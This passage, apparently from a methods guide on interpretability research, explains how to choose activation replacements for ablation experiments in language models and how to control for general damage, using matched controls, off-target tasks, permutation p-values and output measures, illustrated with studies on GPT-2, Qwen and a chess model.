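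Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John". They ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks, not positions. For the median component, the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeros. Zeros therefore did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, and they attribute all of the excess to spoofing.

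The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with a reference ranking, made by substituting activations from the same sentence with different names, which changes little besides the names. The rank correlation with this reference, where 1 means the same order, was 0.907 for the optimal constant, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zeros. The reference is only a partial ablation, so it isn't ground truth, but the correlation for zeros was much lower than for the other methods.

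The optimal constant has drawbacks when the target is a set of positions. A hundred dots in a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per vector would need about 20 million fitted numbers, which could easily overfit a few hundred problems, so it is essential to fit the constant on one set of problems and test it on another. The constant can't hold the answer to any one problem, but it might encode something useful for all of them, such as a push towards the right output format. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may give the later layers some information.

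### The argument about zeros

Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree about which components matter most. Suppose one attention head's output has a mean of length 10 across problems and deviates from that mean by 1 on each problem, while a second head's output has a mean of length 1 and deviates by 4. Zeroing changes the first head's output by about 10 and the second's by about 4, so the first head is likely to look more important. Mean ablation changes them by 1 and 4, so the second is likely to look more important. An experimenter who used only zero ablation might report that the first head performs the task, when it may only supply a constant that later layers depend on. The same can happen with positions, because some carry a large vector that hardly varies between problems.

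Zeroing activations and replacing them with their means can give similar results, however. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, identified five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for mathematics. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. On simple arithmetic the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points, and on general language tests both were 1.0. The differences between the two methods were all smaller than the variation between repetitions, so the choice made little difference for these heads.

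This is good evidence that the five heads compute something specific to each problem. It is weaker evidence that zeros are safe in general, because Bair and colleagues used zeros to find the heads and then checked them with means. The check could have exposed heads that look important only when zeroed, but it couldn't find heads that only mean ablation would have picked out. The researchers also set aside some heads in the first two layers whose removal damaged almost everything. After they zeroed one of these, the model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and gave the same function for testing prime numbers whatever the programming problem. They didn't report mean ablation for those heads, so it's unclear how much of the breakdown came from the zeros themselves.

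Park and colleagues defend using zeros when no sensible reference mean exists. They tested open-ended mathematics problems, where prompts and solutions vary in length, subject and stage of reasoning, so an average at a given position mixes unrelated things. In a pilot on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, they compared replacing five heads that had become active through reasoning training with their means and doing the same to five heads from the original model. Accuracy on AMC, a school mathematics competition, fell from about 60% to about 50% in both cases. Because mean replacement barely distinguished the two groups, they switched to zeros, and they interpret large drops only as evidence that the model can't perform well with those heads completely turned off.

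That is a fair description of what zeros test, but the pilot is a weak reason to prefer them. The two groups of heads may have been equally important, and finding a bigger difference doesn't make a method more accurate. Zeroing the reasoning heads lowered AMC accuracy from 66.2% to 59.0%, and zeroing the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0%. Zeroing a third group, selected for its role in answering trivia questions, lowered the same model's accuracy to 0% on all four benchmarks, including AMC. It seems unlikely that mathematics depends more on trivia heads than on reasoning heads, so general damage to the model is a likelier explanation.

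Taking replacement activations from other examples is harder for written reasoning, where positions rarely line up, than for latent tokens, where the first of four tokens in one example corresponds to the first of four in another. There is therefore little reason to rely on zeros when studying latent tokens.

### Four latent tokens in a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tried several replacements on the same positions, before and after reinforcement learning. The model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, reads a chess position, explains it in five sections and gives a move. Kshirsagar followed Coconut's curriculum to replace the first two sections, on king safety and checks, with four latent tokens, while the model still writes the other three in words. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good legal moves and penalised illegal moves, false claims of checkmate and outputs the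 software couldn't read.

The main measure was the share of legal moves on 100 fixed positions. Besides the clean run, there were five conditions:

- a fixed mean vector, averaged over 30 other boards and written into all four positions
- matched noise, with a new random direction at every position and on every board
- removal of the four positions from the sequence
- removal, followed by padding tokens to restore the original length
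- exact zeros

Kshirsagar later repeated all six conditions on 1,000 positions, but only for the model after reinforcement learning.

| Condition | Legal moves before RL (100 positions) | Legal moves after RL (100 positions) | Legal moves after RL (1,000 positions) | Readable outputs after RL (1,000 positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 48% | 58% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Fixed mean | 48% | 58% | 56.5% | 100% |
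| Matched noise | 48% | 60% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% | 100% |
| Padding | 39% | 53% | 46.1% | 83.3% |
| Exact zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% | 19.0% |

When Kshirsagar replaced the activations at the model's latent reasoning positions with zeros, the share of legal moves fell by 47 points before reinforcement learning and by 49 after it. Filling the same positions with random vectors of normal length hardly changed legality. Random vectors contain no information about the board either, so losing that information can't explain the drop under zeros. A test with zeros alone would have suggested that the model depends heavily on its latent reasoning.

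The replication suggests what went wrong. Under zeros, the software could read a move from only 19.0% of outputs. Of those, 11.3 / 19.0, or 59%, were legal, compared with 56.7% in the clean run. Similarly, 55% of the readable moves under padding were legal. So most of the collapse came from broken formatting. (The few boards on which the model still gave a readable move may have been easier ones, so the 59% doesn't prove that its chess was unharmed.)

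Kshirsagar replaced the positions with padding tokens to test whether any loss from removing them came merely from the shorter sequence. Padding hurt performance more than removal did. Training masks padding tokens, so the model had learned to ignore them, but in this test it had to attend to them. A real token used in a new role can therefore be as far from what the model saw in training as a vector of zeros.

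The fixed mean was a weaker test than it appears, because the latent vectors contained little board-specific content to remove. Kshirsagar compared the vectors that the model produced on different boards and found an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 would mean identical directions. If we again treat the deviations as perpendicular, the deviation δ is only about 9% as long as the shared part μ, so using a separate mean for each position would hardly have changed the inputs. The mean in the experiment changed them more, because the same vector went into all four positions, whose real vectors had similarities of only 0.31 to 0.64 with one another. Noise is the more demanding test because it removes both δ and μ.

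The noise result also doesn't show that the four positions did nothing. The replacements seem to go in as input embeddings, as the real latent vectors do. If so, the model can still read the board from those positions in later layers. Removing the positions prevents this, and it lowered the score by 2.0 points in the replication, a small drop but probably a real one (p = 0.021 on McNemar's test for paired results). Noise lowered the score by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Noise also changed the model's move on 18% of boards before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

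The 1,000 positions include the original 100, so the replication isn't fully independent. The other 900 may also come from the pool Kshirsagar used for reinforcement learning. That would affect overall legality more than comparisons between conditions, and the clean run scored about the same on both sets.

### Two readings of the same pattern

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* tested a model on mathematics and found the same order of damage. Zeros did the most, skipping the latent step did less, and matched noise did the least, which Kshirsagar gives as a loss of 9.5 points. It concluded that the latent step performs computation that is specific to the problem and causally important, but Kshirsagar concluded that the chess model doesn't rely on the content of its latent tokens.

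The drops in the mathematics and chess scores are closer than they look. The mathematics study tested only problems that the model had already solved, so a changed answer could only lower the score. In chess, noise turned 33 legal moves into illegal ones but also turned 21 illegal moves into legal ones, which offset most of the losses. Among the 567 positions where the clean run gave a legal move, the drop was 33 / 567, or 5.8 points. That isn't far from the 9.5-point drop in mathematics, which would be two problems in a sample of 21.

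The mathematics model performed worse when its latent step was skipped, which supports the claim that the step is important. Replacing the activation with zeros had a much larger effect, but this adds little support for that claim. It also can't show that the latent content is specific to each problem, because zeros also broke a chess model whose latent vectors were almost the same on every board. Resampled activations would test specificity better, but neither set of conditions included them.

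### Does the gain lie in the weights?

Kshirsagar also makes the broader claim that latent reasoning mainly shapes the model's weights during training, and that the improvement from reinforcement learning lies in those weights rather than in anything the model computes in its latent tokens. The best evidence is that the improvement stays roughly the same size under every replacement except zeros. Legal moves rose by 10 points in the clean run, 10 with the mean, 12 with noise, 13 with the positions removed and 14 with padding. If reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its latent tokens better, the gain should have shrunk when those tokens were replaced or removed.

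But the model may still have learned to reason better in its three written sections. None of the conditions changed those sections, and reinforcement learning acted directly on them. So the experiment doesn't show whether the model knows more about legal moves or works them out better in those sections. When Kshirsagar moved a third section into latent tokens, legality fell to 19%, which suggests that the written sections matter, although the training may have failed at that stage.

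The claim that latent reasoning shaped the weights in a useful way during training has no suitable control. Showing this would require a model trained on the same curriculum without working latent tokens, like the placeholder model that Aswal and colleagues built. Kshirsagar did apply reinforcement learning to a model that kept all five sections in words, and it reached 52%, but that run also used a higher learning rate and more than three times as many steps. During reinforcement learning, 86.2% of the change in the weights, by squared size, was in the MLPs. This doesn't show that the change caused the improvement, and Kshirsagar leaves the causal test to future work.

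Legality is also a weak measure of chess skill. Only 9% to 10% of moves matched a chess engine's first choice throughout, so the results don't cover the kind of planning where latent reasoning might be most useful. *The Weight of Silence* is a single-author preprint with one training run for each model. In two evaluations on the same 100 positions, the same trained model scored 61% and 58%, so differences of two or three points in the smaller test mean little.

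### A rule for choosing

A good default is the mean activation over separate problems of the same kind, computed for each position where the positions line up. The experimenter should also test resampled activations, because the two replacements have different weaknesses. The mean may be a state that no run produces, while a resampled activation brings in information that is false for the current problem. If both lower accuracy by more than matched controls do, the answer probably depends on problem-specific information at the ablated position. If only resampling does, the model may use information about the problem when the position contains it, but be able to answer without it.

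If accuracy holds up under both replacements, matched noise can show whether the model needs the shared part of the activation. If accuracy drops under noise but not under the mean, this suggests that later layers need a typical activation at that position, regardless of which problem the model is solving.

Zeros work best as a stress test. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model probably doesn't need that activation, at least when it can reach the answer another way. A drop that appears only with zeros supports no conclusion about the activation's content. If no reference mean makes sense, the experimenter can resample from tokens of the same type in other solutions before using zeros, and should count unreadable outputs separately from wrong answers. The optimal constant is worth fitting when a drop persists under both the mean and resampling and its size matters a lot.

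As with the positions, the experimenter should settle on the set of replacements before seeing any results, and report all of them.

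## Controlling for the general damage any ablation does

Even a carefully chosen replacement can do general damage, so a raw drop in accuracy may include that damage as well as the loss the experimenter wants to measure.

General damage can account for almost all of the accuracy lost in an ablation. *CALR* (2026) tested a latent-reasoning model that scored 43%. Deleting its latent positions, or filling them with random vectors of normal length, cut accuracy to 1%. Accuracy was still 42% when the positions were filled with latent vectors from a different problem, and 43% when they were filled with a constant. The model needed vectors of a familiar kind at those positions, but they didn't have to come from the problem it was solving.

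In that case, trying other replacements revealed the general damage. It won't always, so the experimenter also needs to measure how much harm the same operation does elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes directions from the residual stream. Because removing any directions does some damage, its null hypothesis is that removing random ones at the same layers does just as much. The results in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) fit the null hypothesis well, since removing chosen groups of layers left about the same average accuracy as removing equal numbers of random layers.

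For positions, the calculation is

specific effect = drop under the target ablation − average drop under matched controls

### Matching the control positions

If the hypothesis is that the model stores Mozart's age in the last ten of the hundred dots, the controls could be other sets of ten dots, overwritten at the same layers with the same kind of replacement. These sets should also resemble the last ten in their distance from the answer, the attention they receive and how much the replacement changes their activations.

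The number of ablated components and their layers are the easiest properties to match in a control. For every layer in which *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated k target attention heads in a reasoning model, it ablated k other heads from the same layer as a control. Matching the layer matters because ablation does much more damage in some layers than in others. In the hybrid-model study, the results of removing six random layers varied widely because some draws included critical early layers.

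Distance from the answer matters as well. *Positions Are Not Facts* masked part of a 127-token note in a model's prompt. With the full note visible, the model gave 146 correct answers out of 240. Masking the first 31 tokens left 8 correct, while masking 31 tokens in the middle or at the end left 163 and 149. Using the opening window as the control would put general damage at 57.5 percentage points, and almost no target could exceed that. Using the middle window would put it at minus 7 points. Masking the whole note left 39 correct answers, so masking more tokens doesn't always do more harm.

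The last ten dots are closer to the answer than any control positions can be. One solution is to ablate dots 1–10, 11–20 and so on up to 81–90, and see whether the damage grows towards the answer. If it does, ablating the last ten dots has to do more damage than the trend predicts, as well as more than the average control ablation.

Controls should also come from the same region of the text as the tokens being tested. *Random Attention* (2026), a study of deleting KV-cache entries to save memory, found that the prompt is fragile, while written reasoning repeats what the model needs often enough to withstand random deletions. Using prompt tokens as controls for a reasoning step would therefore probably exaggerate the general damage.

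One can measure how much attention a position receives by averaging the attention from later positions over heads and layers in the clean run. Attention sinks are the extreme case. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the first token's vector in LLaMA3 8B grows to about a thousand times the usual length. Zeroing one MLP's contribution to that token prevented the growth and removed the sink at every layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models trained with a start marker perform much worse without it. A control set that includes a sink will therefore overstate general damage.

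The size of the change is the distance between the original activation and its replacement, ‖v − h‖. The same replacement rule can produce a much larger change at one position than at another. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for size when they ablated features that a model uses both when answering directly and when answering after written reasoning. As controls, they ablated equal numbers of random features and, separately, features whose removal changed the activation by a similar amount. Both controls barely lowered the probability of the answer, so neither the number of features nor the size of the edit explains the effect of ablating the shared features.

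The conclusion can depend on which property is used to match the controls. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one attention head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activation lengths, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output weights of similar size.

Controls can match the target too closely. If a dot holds the 35 and the model uses it, later positions will probably attend to that dot more than to an idle one. Mean ablation will probably also change its activation more, because it removes the part specific to the problem. Controls that match the target on both may therefore be other positions that matter, which would hide a real effect. It makes sense to report one comparison matched on number of positions, layer and region, and another that also matches attention and the size of the activation change. If only the looser comparison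 shows a specific effect, general damage remains a plausible explanation.

Using unimportant positions as controls can exaggerate the specific effect of an ablation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scored the tokens in written reasoning, then deleted or masked 20% of them. Removing high-scoring windows did the most harm, removing random ones did less, and removing low-scoring ones did the least. Using the low-scoring windows as controls, rather than the random ones, would have exaggerated the effect specific to the high-scoring windows.

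If the hypothesis concerns all hundred dots, there may be no good control positions left. An experimenter could add a neutral sentence after the question and ablate that, but the model might use the sentence's tokens the same way it uses the dots.

### An off-target task

Comparing against matched positions can't rule out that ablating the target positions does unusual damage on every task. To test this, the experimenter repeats both ablations on an off-target task, which shouldn't need the target positions. For the dots, this could be answering questions such as "Who composed *The Magic Flute*?" in the same prompt format, provided the model answers them equally well without dots.

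*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares ablating features that seem to respond to grammatical errors with ablating equal numbers of random features. To count as specific, the targeted ablation must affect ungrammatical sentences more than the random ablation does, and grammatical sentences about as little. The gap between the two kinds of sentence must also be larger than under random ablation.

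A single off-target task may happen to be a poor choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids relying on one by ablating each task's circuit and measuring accuracy on all the other tasks.

Off-target damage can also be measured from the same outputs as the target behavior. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how often models explicitly correct themselves after an experimenter pushes their activations off course. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating control features matched on how often and how strongly they activate gave a rate of 4.2%. First-attempt quality changed by similar amounts under both ablations, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the fall in self-correction. However, the rates are low, and the study used only three sets of control features.

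### Checks on format and fluency

A model may score lower after an ablation because it stops producing readable answers. This happened to the chess model when Kshirsagar replaced its latent tokens with zeros. The experimenter should report the share of readable outputs, their length and how repetitive they are, for both the target and control ablations.

These checks are still necessary with matched controls. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) disabled the weights that compute attention keys in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma-3-1B. Answers were about a tenth as long as under matched random damage, and their vocabulary was about a third as varied. Almost any task would show a large specific effect under this ablation, because only the targeted damage stops the model from writing normally.

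### Positive controls and sham edits

If an ablation has no effect, the code may have failed to edit the model. A positive control checks for this by applying the same code to a position already known to matter. In the Mozart prompt, that could be the number 93, whose input embedding the model needs to get the sum right. If overwriting it doesn't hurt accuracy either, a null result at the dots isn't evidence that the dots don't matter.

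A positive result can also come from faulty code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a natural way of zeroing an attention head in GPT-2 small fails to isolate the head, because it zeroes part of the attention block's output after the heads have been mixed together. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

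A position edit can land on the wrong token. For example, if the experimenter overlooks a start marker that the tokenizer adds, every edit lands one place too early. The experimenter can check that only the intended positions changed at the edited layer, and that removing the edit restores the original output. A sham edit, which writes the original activation back unchanged, should have no effect beyond rounding error.

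### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An experimenter overwrites the target positions and, separately, many sets of matched control positions, on two tasks.

| | Clean run | Target ablation | Matched controls (average) | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target task | 80% | 45% | 68% | 23 points |
| Off-target task | 90% | 79% | 80% | 1 point |

On the target task, the raw drop is 80 − 45 = 35 points. The controls drop by 80 − 68 = 12 points, so general damage accounts for about a third of the raw drop, and the specific effect is the remaining 35 − 12 = 23 points.

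On the off-target task, the target ablation lowers the score by 90 − 79 = 11 points, but the controls lower it by 90 − 80 = 10 points. The effect specific to the target positions is therefore only 1 point, so the 11-point drop is not good evidence that those positions matter for this task.

The difference between the two specific effects is 23 − 1 = 22 points. Subtracting the controls removes the damage that any ablation of this size tends to do, and subtracting the off-target effect removes any extra damage that ablating these positions does on every task. The remaining 22 points are evidence that the target task depends on these positions in particular.

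### When the subtraction misleads

The subtraction needs room for accuracy to fall. If the controls already bring the target task down to 0%, the target ablation can't do any worse, and the specific effect will be zero or negative whatever the positions do. An off-target task that starts near 0% has the same problem, and makes any ablation look specific because it has nothing to lose. A very easy off-target task can also hide damage, because the model may become much less confident and still give the right answer. (Measures other than accuracy can help with both problems.)

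The formula also assumes that general and specific damage are additive, which may not be true. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed attention heads from four small models and found that accuracy on GSM8K held steady at first, then fell sharply. Removing the 40 of 336 heads selected as least important halved the accuracy of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the control ablations bring a model close to such a drop, a target ablation that does only slightly more damage can appear to have a large specific effect. Ablating fewer positions, or several different numbers of them, would help reveal this.

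General damage sometimes removes a fixed share of the correct answers instead of a fixed number of points, and accuracies are then better compared as ratios. In the worked example, accuracy under the target ablation is 45/68, or 66%, of accuracy under the controls on the target task, and 79/80, or 99%, on the off-target task. Ratios and point differences lead to the same conclusion here. If they disagree in a real experiment, the conclusion depends on an assumption about how general and specific damage combine.

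The effects of ablating positions one at a time may not sum to the effect of ablating them together. Mishra found an extreme case of this with MLP neurons. Ablating a group of 100 neurons raised the model's loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the neurons' individual effects summed to a negative number in all 50. To measure the effect of ten dots, the experimenter should ablate all ten together, and do the same for each control set.

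A specific effect is negative when the control ablation does more damage than the targeted one. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing the directions from which a probe could read nesting depth had a negligible effect, while removing a few random directions did much more harm. This suggests that the model relied on the probed directions less than on typical ones, but it doesn't mean that the probed directions were hindering the model.

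The comparison between targeted and random ablations also weakens as the target grows. When *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use* removed all 64 directions, the two ablations were identical. *Thought Anchors* had a milder form of this problem with its largest set, 512 heads. Most of the heads in some layers were targets, so the controls had to overlap with them. Similarly, an experimenter who ablates the positions of ninety out of a hundred dots has only ten left for controls.

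### A p-value from many control draws

The average of a few random controls can be badly misleading. Mishra ablated a single head that seemed unusually important in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. When Mishra ablated three randomly chosen early-layer heads, one at a time, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for the first, rose by 1.8 for the second and fell by 45.4 for the third. The average drop is 14.9 points, which isn't close to any of the three results. With only one control, general damage could have seemed to explain most of the original 67.4-point drop or almost none of it, depending on which head was chosen.

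*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found similar variation with ten draws. On one task in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, ablating the target heads lowered the score by 38 points. Ablating the controls lowered it by 21 points on average, but the results ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73.

With enough draws, the experimenter can rank the target among the controls. If B is the number of control sets and k is the number that do at least as much damage as the target, then

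p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the target were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 sets, so its chance of ranking in the top k + 1 would be (k + 1)/(B + 1). Adding 1 to both k and B counts the target itself, which means p can never be zero.

With Mishra's three draws, p can't be lower than 1/4, so even a drop of 67 points can't be significant. It takes at least 19 draws to reach 0.05. Mishra draws no conclusion from the experiment and calls for 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers and a check of the output format. Ten would be too few for this test, because the lowest possible p is 1/11, or 0.09. In the Pythia example, at least one of the ten controls did more damage than the target, so p is at least 2/11, or 0.18.

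A control run counts as a new draw only if it uses a new control set. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* trained its control with three random seeds but used the same random directions each time, and acknowledges that the three runs amount to one draw.

The ranking is only fair if the experimenter chose the target without seeing the results used in the test.

### Five heads against a thousand controls

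Huang's study of GPT-2 small combines most of these precautions. The target task was to copy a sequence. The model read four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to give the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the right word fell. She chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples, then tested them on another 100.

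On the new examples, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029, and 1,000 more from the same layers as the target heads, whose average effect was 0.051. No set in either group had as large an effect as the target heads, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for both. Subtracting the layer-matched average leaves a specific effect of 0.412 − 0.051 = 0.361.

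The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is much weaker. On an off-target arithmetic task, zeroing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.273, so the effect on copying was only 0.139 larger. For the random sets, the same difference averaged 0.011. Ranking the selected heads against the random sets by this difference gave p = 0.078. Huang then committed to reporting the result of a larger test before running it. With 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads reliably matter more than most, but much of their effect may be general damage. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads appeared to be specific to copying (p = 0.001).

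The off-target task was not ideal, because GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions right. Log-probability can still fall when accuracy is zero, but it is unclear what a fall means for answers the model never gives. Huang also used only zero ablation, which she acknowledges as a limitation. The 1,000 controls are averages of single-head effects she had already measured, so they don't show the effect of ablating five heads together.

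### What carries over from heads to positions

The reasons for using many draws, separate test problems and an off-target task apply equally to positions. The results with the note in *Positions Are Not Facts* suggest that damage can be just as uneven across positions as across heads, since ablating one window lowered the score by 57.5 points and ablating two others of the same size did not lower it at all.

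Effect sizes from head ablation don't carry over to position ablation. An attention head operates at every position, so ablating it at all of them disturbs the model's processing of the whole prompt, while ablating a position affects only that position and any later computation that uses it. Position ablation also needs a rule for matching positions across problems, because a position, unlike a head, isn't the same component in every problem.

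If the target is always the last ten dots, each control draw should also fix one location, such as dots 41 to 50, and use it for all the problems. Any quirk of the target location affects every problem. Choosing new random positions for every problem gives a stable average, but it also averages out the quirks of the control locations. The controls will then vary too little, and p will be too small.

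Huang's shortcut of averaging the effects of single ablations is also risky for positions. If two dots hold copies of the 35, ablating either one alone may do nothing, so the average would miss the effect of ablating both. Ablating each control set as a whole takes more computation but gives a fairer comparison.

### Comparing positions within one prompt

Different parts of the same prompt can serve as controls for one another. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B logic problems made up of facts, a logical expression and a query. They replaced the activations of one part at a time with a mean. In a few early layers, ablating any of the three parts had a large effect, which is the pattern general damage would produce. They therefore put little weight on individual peaks and looked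 at the order of the effects across layers. The effects were concentrated in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the expression and late layers for the query.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* compared single tokens in this way. Gemma 3 27B was shown a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked to reply Y or N depending on whether the answer was correct. The means for the five ablated positions came from 200 trials, separate from the 1,000 test trials and balanced between right and wrong answers and between Y and N replies. The measure was d′, which is 0 when a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the clean run, d′ was about 1.2.

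| Position ablated | Effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | Falls to −0.21 at layer 22, back to normal by layer 30 |
| Line break after the answer | Changes by at most 0.06 at any layer |
| Next token after the line break | Changes by less than 0.03 at any layer |
| Ninth token after the line break | Changes by less than 0.03 at any layer |
| Last token of the prompt | No effect in early and middle layers, falls to 0 at layers 40 to 60 |

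The results at the two instruction tokens after the line break show that overwriting a single position with its mean does very little general damage in this prompt. The last answer token and the last prompt token are positive controls, because the same operation there destroyed the model's ability to detect errors. A faulty script or an insensitive measure is therefore unlikely to explain the null result at the line break. Overwriting either of the two control positions did damage at only some layers.

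But *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* doesn't match the five positions on attention or on the size of the change, and two ordinary tokens are far too few for a p-value. The two large effects also have simple explanations. The last answer token holds part of the answer that the model is supposed to check, as the paper acknowledges, and the last prompt token is where the model produces its Y or N.

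Ablating the line break together with the last answer token did more harm than ablating the answer token alone, with d′ at layer 27 falling to 0.31 rather than 0.82. The joint ablation also overwrites one more position, so some of the extra harm could be general damage. A matched control would ablate the answer token together with one of the instruction tokens. Ablating the instruction tokens on their own had almost no effect, so general damage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but only the joint control could confirm that.

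## Measuring the change and testing it

Most of the results so far have been drops in accuracy. Accuracy changes only when an ablation changes an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so an experimenter who reports only accuracy can miss a large effect. A drop of a few points may also be due to chance.

### What each measure picks up

Suppose the model answers the Mozart question with a single token, and only three tokens are at all likely: the right answer "128", Beethoven's "149", and an irrelevant "the". The probabilities are invented.

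| | P("128") | P("149") | P("the") | Answer | Log-probability of "128" | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 97% | 2% | 1% | Right | −0.03 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Ablation A | 60% | 39% | 1% | Right | −0.51 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Ablation B | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | Wrong | −2.30 | 4.6 | 2.22 |

A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so for "128" and "149" in the clean run it is ln(97/2), or 3.9. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution with the clean one, adding up over all tokens t:

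KL = Σ P_clean(t) × ln(P_clean(t) / P_ablated(t))

Accuracy doesn't change under ablation A, although the model has gone from near certainty to near-even odds. Under ablation B, the model now answers "the", but the logit difference has gone up because "149" lost even more probability than "128" did. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar false positive when an experimenter copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Any edit that damages the model indiscriminately will lower the logit of the wrong answer it was favouring, which improves the logit difference.

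They still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Each part of a transformer adds to the logits, so a contribution of a given size changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever its starting value. But adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure therefore affects which positions look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL, and the last token of the subject stood out much more when measured by probability than by logit difference.

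Log-probability changes little when a model is nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit but raises its log-probability by only 0.01. The paper instead uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which also rises by 9.22. An ablation can therefore remove most of a very confident model's margin while barely changing the log-probability.

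KL divergence is sensitive to almost any change in the output, including unimportant ones, and doesn't show whether a change is harmful or helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing all of these measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. But the experimenter should choose the main measure in advance, because picking the best of five results afterward makes a chance effect more likely to look impressive.

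### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test usually can't fall much below the level of guessing, so a score of 25% on five-option questions can drop by only about 5 points. When accuracy is close to its maximum, a measure of confidence is more informative, as with ablation A.

An ablation that only cancels the benefit of the dots should not lower accuracy below the model's accuracy without dots, which may be well above zero. DeepSeek V3, for example, got 54% of the addition questions right without dots. If an ablation lowered its accuracy to 20%, that would suggest the ablation had also damaged something the model uses when there are no dots.

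Some papers rescale the measure to make such endpoints explicit. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning, calibrates its logit difference to lie between 0 and 1, using the model's outputs on the original and altered prompts. This makes experiments easier to compare, but the scale becomes unstable if the two endpoints are close together.

### Counting flips

The flip rate counts every changed answer, while the accuracy drop counts only the net loss of right ones:

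flip rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right + wrong to a different wrong answer) / number of problems

accuracy drop = (right to wrong − wrong to right) / number of problems

If an ablation makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate includes all twenty changes. Its weakness is that it gives a change from one wrong number to another the same weight as the loss of a right answer. If the software compares answers as text, a change from "128" to "128 years" may also count as a flip.

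The number of flipped answers also needs to be compared with a baseline. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in the latent tokens to which the model's loss was most sensitive, then amplified them by up to a hundred times. On arithmetic, this flipped about as many answers as amplifying random directions did, so those flips provide little evidence about the chosen directions. Removing the chosen directions was more informative because it lowered arithmetic performance, while removing random ones barely changed it.

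### Scoring a fixed answer or letting the model write

The experimenter can use teacher forcing, which means supplying the right answer and measuring the probability the model gives to each token in that answer. This avoids the randomness of sampling and gives a graded score for every problem. But the model might never have written the answer in that form, or might have worked something out first.

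A model that writes freely can sometimes recover from an ablation. Suppose the ablation removes the 35 from the dots, and the model then writes "Mozart died at 35, so the sum is 128". Accuracy doesn't drop, even though the model lost the stored number. A teacher-forced score taken directly after the dots would probably have fallen, because it tests whether the model needs the position to answer immediately. Free generation tests whether the model still needs the position when it can reason in words. The experimenter can separate the two by limiting the model to a bare answer in one condition and letting it write in another.

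Free generation also complicates KL divergence, because after the first word that differs, the two runs are continuing different texts. Fixed phrases can dilute a KL divergence averaged over an output. Aswal and colleagues skipped openings such as "The answer is" when they computed this average.

Different ways of reading out a model's answer can even give opposite impressions. Li and colleagues tracked latent reasoning on yes-or-no prompts that the model had answered both ways across repeated runs. Teacher-forced scores suggested that the model strongly favoured one answer from early on, but a probe on the same latent steps suggested that both answers kept substantial support until a sharp drop at the last step.

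### Zeroing latent steps in Coconut and CODI

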